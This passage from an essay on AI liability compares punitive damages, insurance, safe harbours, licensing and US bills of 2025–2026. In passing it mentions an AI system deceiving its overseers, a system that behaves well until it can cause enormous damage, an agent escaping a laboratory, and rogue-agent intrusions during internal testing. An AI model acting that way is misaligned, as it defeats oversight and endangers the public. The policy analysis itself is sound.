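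He also replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation because they think the odds are unknowable. But a regulator can require monitors in dangerous tests after deciding only that the risk clearly justifies their cost, whereas a court has to set a specific sum. Random errors in that sum would matter less than they seem to, because a developer responds to the award it expects on average. A consistent bias would matter more, and jurors who have just heard how an AI system deceived its overseers may find it hard to set that aside when they estimate what the developer should have known.

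### When small accidents and catastrophes come apart

Extra damages make developers reduce the catastrophic risk only if there is no cheaper way to avoid the damages. Suppose a $3 million filter prevents 90% of the accidents the lab could pay for but doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. If courts always added $1 billion in damages after each such accident, the filter would cut the lab's expected extra damages from $10 million to $1 million. The lab would buy the filter, and the public would get fewer warnings of the catastrophic risk even though that risk hadn't fallen.

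Weil's formula is meant to prevent this. Because payable accidents are now a tenth as likely, C_T falls and the award for each accident rises to $10 billion. The lab still expects to pay $10 million, so it gains only by reducing the catastrophic risk. This works only if the court notices that accidents have become rarer and the lab can afford $10 billion. A start-up with $300,000 couldn't pay even the original award.

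If the filter stopped every accident small enough for the lab to pay for, the lab would pay no punitive damages. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that his framework would not work well if developers expected warning incidents to be rare. Punitive damages seem more promising for systems that fail often and clumsily than for a system that understands its situation, which might behave well until it could do enormous damage, leaving no smaller harm to sue over.

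### Insurance, immunity or a licence

There are other ways to influence a developer that can't pay. The table shows the expected cost under several rules for the robot developer with $300,000 discussed earlier. The insurance covers the full $1 million.

| | Neither | Testing only | Testing and stop control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $12,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 |
| Insurance priced by precautions | $40,000 | $30,000 | $28,000 |
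| Insurance at one price for everyone | $40,000 | $50,000 | $58,000 |
| Immunity for developers that test | $12,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 |
| Licence that requires both | Not allowed | Not allowed | $21,000 |

Compulsory insurance restores the right incentives if the insurer can see which precautions the developer takes and sets the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't see them, the developer pays the same premium either way and saves money by skipping them. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

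Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm overall despite moral hazard. They can leave some of each loss with the policyholder, inspect its work or refuse to cover it. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, and have sometimes helped policyholders hide information. Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophic risks from a few major AI developers, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together. Developers could not satisfy it with a captive, an insurer that belongs to the company it insures. This makes sense, because a captive adds neither outside money nor an outsider's judgment. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject.)

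The insurance market is not ready for such a requirement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from existing policies that neither mention nor price the risk. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies, which protects the insurers but leaves more businesses uncovered. Past losses are a poor guide to future ones because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. More than 80% of deployments rely on three companies' models, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once.

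Trout and colleagues think insurers could provide billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they cooperate. That would be plenty for a robot fleet but would pay less than 1% of a $1 trillion loss. For the worst cases, they suggest a mutual insurer for developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens) and government backing. Weil's version of compulsory insurance would not need to cover everything, because the insurer would also pay the punitive damages. A developer that could neither find an insurer for its system nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself would not be allowed to release it.

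Friedman would instead make rival labs pay whatever the responsible lab can't. Each would then have a reason to watch the others and share safety tools with them. To limit moral hazard, the rivals would normally pay only after the responsible lab had run out of money. Their shares would depend on measures such as computing power, number of parameters and revenue from AI. Those measures are easy to check, but they track size more than safety, so a lab that halved its chance of causing a disaster but stayed the same size would owe the same share.

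### Capped liability and shared funds

Nuclear power is a precedent for combining these ideas. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of an American nuclear plant buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats this as the closest parallel to frontier AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit and required to carry insurance, and that nobody else should be liable.

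Victims would know whom to sue and could count on some money. But capping a developer's liability at $16 billion gives it the same incentives as if it had only $16 billion to lose. The scheme would be an improvement for a lab worth $1 billion, because the lab would have to insure itself for more than it could otherwise lose, but a lab worth $200 billion would have less reason to be careful than it has now.

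Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that capping reactor operators' liability does little harm because regulators know how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He concludes that the model makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims. Weil is right about the cap, but the shared payments could still encourage operators to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded an organisation that inspects their plants, although pressure from regulators and the public may explain this better than liability does.

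A fund could also pay victims without anyone having to prove fault, an approach Haykel calls the "net". The fund's effect on developers depends on how it raises the money. A flat fee of $400 per robot would give them no reason to test, but a lower fee for robots with a reliable stop control would encourage developers to include one, as well-priced insurance would.

### Safe harbours and licences

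A safe harbour, which protects a developer from liability for meeting certain conditions, can do better than strict liability. The developer with $300,000 takes no precautions under strict liability. If testing earned the developer immunity, its cost would fall from $12,000 to $10,000, so it would test, and the chance of an injury would halve. The pedestrian would be safer, but she would lose her claim to the $300,000.

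But suppose the law offered immunity only to developers that took both precautions. Together the precautions cost $18,000, which is more than the $12,000 of liability the developer would escape, so it would ignore the offer. A nearly judgment-proof developer has little liability to escape, so a voluntary safe harbour gives it no reason to spend much on safety. If a developer could pay the full $1 million, immunity for testing alone would make matters worse, because the developer would drop the stop control that strict liability had made worthwhile.

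A licensing authority can require both precautions however little money the developer has. The great advantage of licensing for catastrophic harm is that it doesn't rely on anyone paying afterwards. But the authority has to know what to require, and Weil argues that rules are good at spreading known safety practices but poor at producing new ones. That is a reason to keep liability alongside licensing, not to do without licensing. If nobody knows how to make a model safe enough, the authority can at least block its release, which a court can't do by awarding damages later.

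### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. Hawley argued in his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) that people should be able to sue AI companies just as they can sue a toymaker whose faulty product hurts their child. The bill would make both developers and deployers liable and limit the waivers they can put in contracts. It would apply to suits brought after enactment even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) records the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee.

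Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 goes further in some respects. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, it would cover financial harm, which products liability usually excludes, and make developers and deployers jointly liable when both contributed to the harm. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", claimants would not have to show that a better design existed. The draft would also override some state laws.

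The intrusions of July 2026 led to more proposals. On 30 September, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

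Such laws could help Hugging Face or the pedestrian, and they would improve the incentives of companies that can pay. They would do much less about a $1 trillion loss, because making a claim easier to win doesn't give the defendant more money.

### Bills that would protect developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act addresses a much narrower problem with a safe harbour that would protect developers from liability for errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems at work. According to PYMNTS, a developer would qualify only if it published its key design specifications and a model card, which describes how the model performs. The U.S. Senate text still allows claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The rationale for the safe harbour is that a well-informed doctor can catch the system's mistakes. This is reasonable when the mistake is an unlikely diagnosis,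 but it doesn't apply to an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private organisations approved by the state certify AI models. The original version gave developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year. Its effect would have depended on how strict the certifiers were, and they might have competed for business by requiring less of developers.

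Illinois has considered the broadest protection. Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes the bill as protecting frontier developers when someone uses their models to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or to cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer would have to publish safety reports, and would lose its protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

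Under the bill's threshold, a careless developer would owe compensation if its model injured 99 people but might owe nothing if the model injured 100. For the largest disasters, the bill would remove what little incentive a judgment-proof developer still has to take care. In exchange, the public would get the developer's reports about itself.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

OpenAI backed SB 3444. The company had already asked for federal protection from state rules in its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan. The submission proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the government access and information in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures.

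Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. According to Fortune, it would require developers to publish safety plans and would set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

Anthropic set out its view of catastrophic liability in a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. It wanted the state to rely less on enforcement before harm occurred and more on deterrence. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of a company's safety plan would help decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. This approach would preserve more liability than OpenAI's, but it would rely on deterrence for harms too large for any company to pay for, where rules that let regulators act early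 are most valuable.

### Federal law against state law

Most accident law in the United States is state law, so Congress could greatly change developers' liability by overriding (preempting) it. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set out to challenge state AI regulations, but an order can't abolish state tort law on its own. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) points out that companies still face the product claims that courts have begun to allow.

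In June 2026 Rep. Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan and Obernolte rewrote part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act and introduced it in July with four colleagues from both parties. Trahan's office's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* lists the act's main requirements for large developers: risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports.

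The new version would override state law only on the catastrophic risks that the bill addresses. That limit persuaded the advocacy group Public Knowledge to support the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Courts could read the override as covering only state rules on audits and reports, or also suits for damages after a catastrophe. If it also covers those suits, a developer could comply with the federal rules and owe victims nothing under state law.

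The proposal closest to licensing is a Senate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill in September. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

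The July intrusions happened during internal testing, so a power to block releases would not have stopped them. To prevent accidents like those, an authority would need some control over how labs train and test their models before release. Any federal bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.
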